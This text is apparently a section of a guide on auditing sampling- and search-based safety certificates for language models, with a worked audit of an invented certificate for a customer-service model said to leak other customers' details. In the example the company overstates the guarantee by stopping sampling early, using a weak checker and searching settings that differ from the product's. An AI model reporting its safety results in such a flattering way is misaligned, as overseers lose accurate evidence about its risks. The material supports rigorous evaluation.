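If a guarantee is based on sampling, the reviewer should ask for a dated plan that fixes the number of draws, the stopping rule and the number of inputs or model versions under test. An unusual sample size, such as 401, suggests that the evaluator stopped when the result looked good. The evaluator can correct this by drawing a new sample under a fixed plan, or by using a confidence sequence from the start.

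A third party also needs the exact input tokens, the checker's code and version, the software versions and the evaluator's records. Suresh and colleagues provide their scripts and the fixed seeds used to generate their inputs. They suggest that anyone adopting a model recompute its certified rate under their own conditions.

Checking a search often takes less computation than repeating it. To confirm a risky verdict at a threshold of 0.9, a reviewer needs only violating prefixes with a total probability above 0.1, which the toy model's first forward pass already provides. To confirm a safe verdict, the reviewer has to recompute passing responses with a total probability of at least 0.9.

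A sample is harder to reproduce, because even the same random seed can give different responses on a busy server. The evaluator should therefore keep every response and its label, so that a reviewer can run the checker on them again and compare the rate with that of a fresh sample.

### An audit of a short certificate

Suppose a company submits this certificate for an invented customer-service model:

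> Model S-8B reveals another customer's details in at most 2% of its responses to our standard account question. In a tree search, 98% of responses passed. Our classifier agrees with staff on 96% of 500 labelled responses. In a live test, the failure rate was below 2% after 401 responses.

The reviewer asks for the records and goes through the checks in order.

1. **Model.** The search used 16-bit weights, temperature 1 and a limit of 32 tokens. The product uses 8-bit weights, temperature 0.7 and a limit of 200 tokens, so the search does not cover it.
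2. **Checker.** The 500 labelled responses include 20 violations, of which the classifier caught 12. It also failed 12 of the 480 clean responses. A checker that passed everything would have reached the same 96% agreement.
3. **Unexplored probability.** Responses with a total probability of 0.931 passed and 0.019 failed. The company divided 0.931 by their sum, 0.950, to get 98%, which ignores the remaining 0.05. The classifier's failure rate could be as high as 6.9%, even for the model that the company searched.
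4. **Stopping rule.** The live test found 8 failures in 401 responses. The company had set no sample size and stopped as soon as the rate fell below 2%, so an ordinary confidence interval does not apply.
5. **Recomputation.** The certificate gives no checksum, input text or classifier version.

The company supplies the missing details and repeats the search with the product's weights and settings. Replies to this question are short and repetitive, so the search resolves all but 0.020 of the probability, with 0.962 passing and 0.018 failing. The classifier's failure rate is therefore between 1.8% and 3.8%.

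The reviewer first tries to correct for the classifier's errors. The 95% intervals from the labelled responses put the detection rate at 36% or more and the false-alarm rate at 1.3% or more. With a measured rate of 3.8%, the formula gives (0.038 − 0.013)/(0.36 − 0.013), or about 7.2%. This is a valid upper limit at 95% confidence but far too high to support a claim of 2%.

Staff then read all 150 complete responses that the search classified and find violations with a total probability of 0.011. The search left a probability of 0.020 unresolved, so the violation rate is between 1.1% and 3.1%. When the company repeats the search under different server loads, these limits move by up to 0.2 percentage points, so the reviewer widens the range by 0.5 points on each side.

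The revised certificate puts the violation rate between 0.6% and 3.6% for this exact input and the product's weights and settings. This range relies on staff judgments of what counts as a violation and on an empirical margin for numerical variation. It includes values on both sides of 2%, so the certificate neither confirms nor rules out a rate of 2% or less. To settle the question, the company has to search further into the 2% that remains unresolved and reduce the numerical variation.
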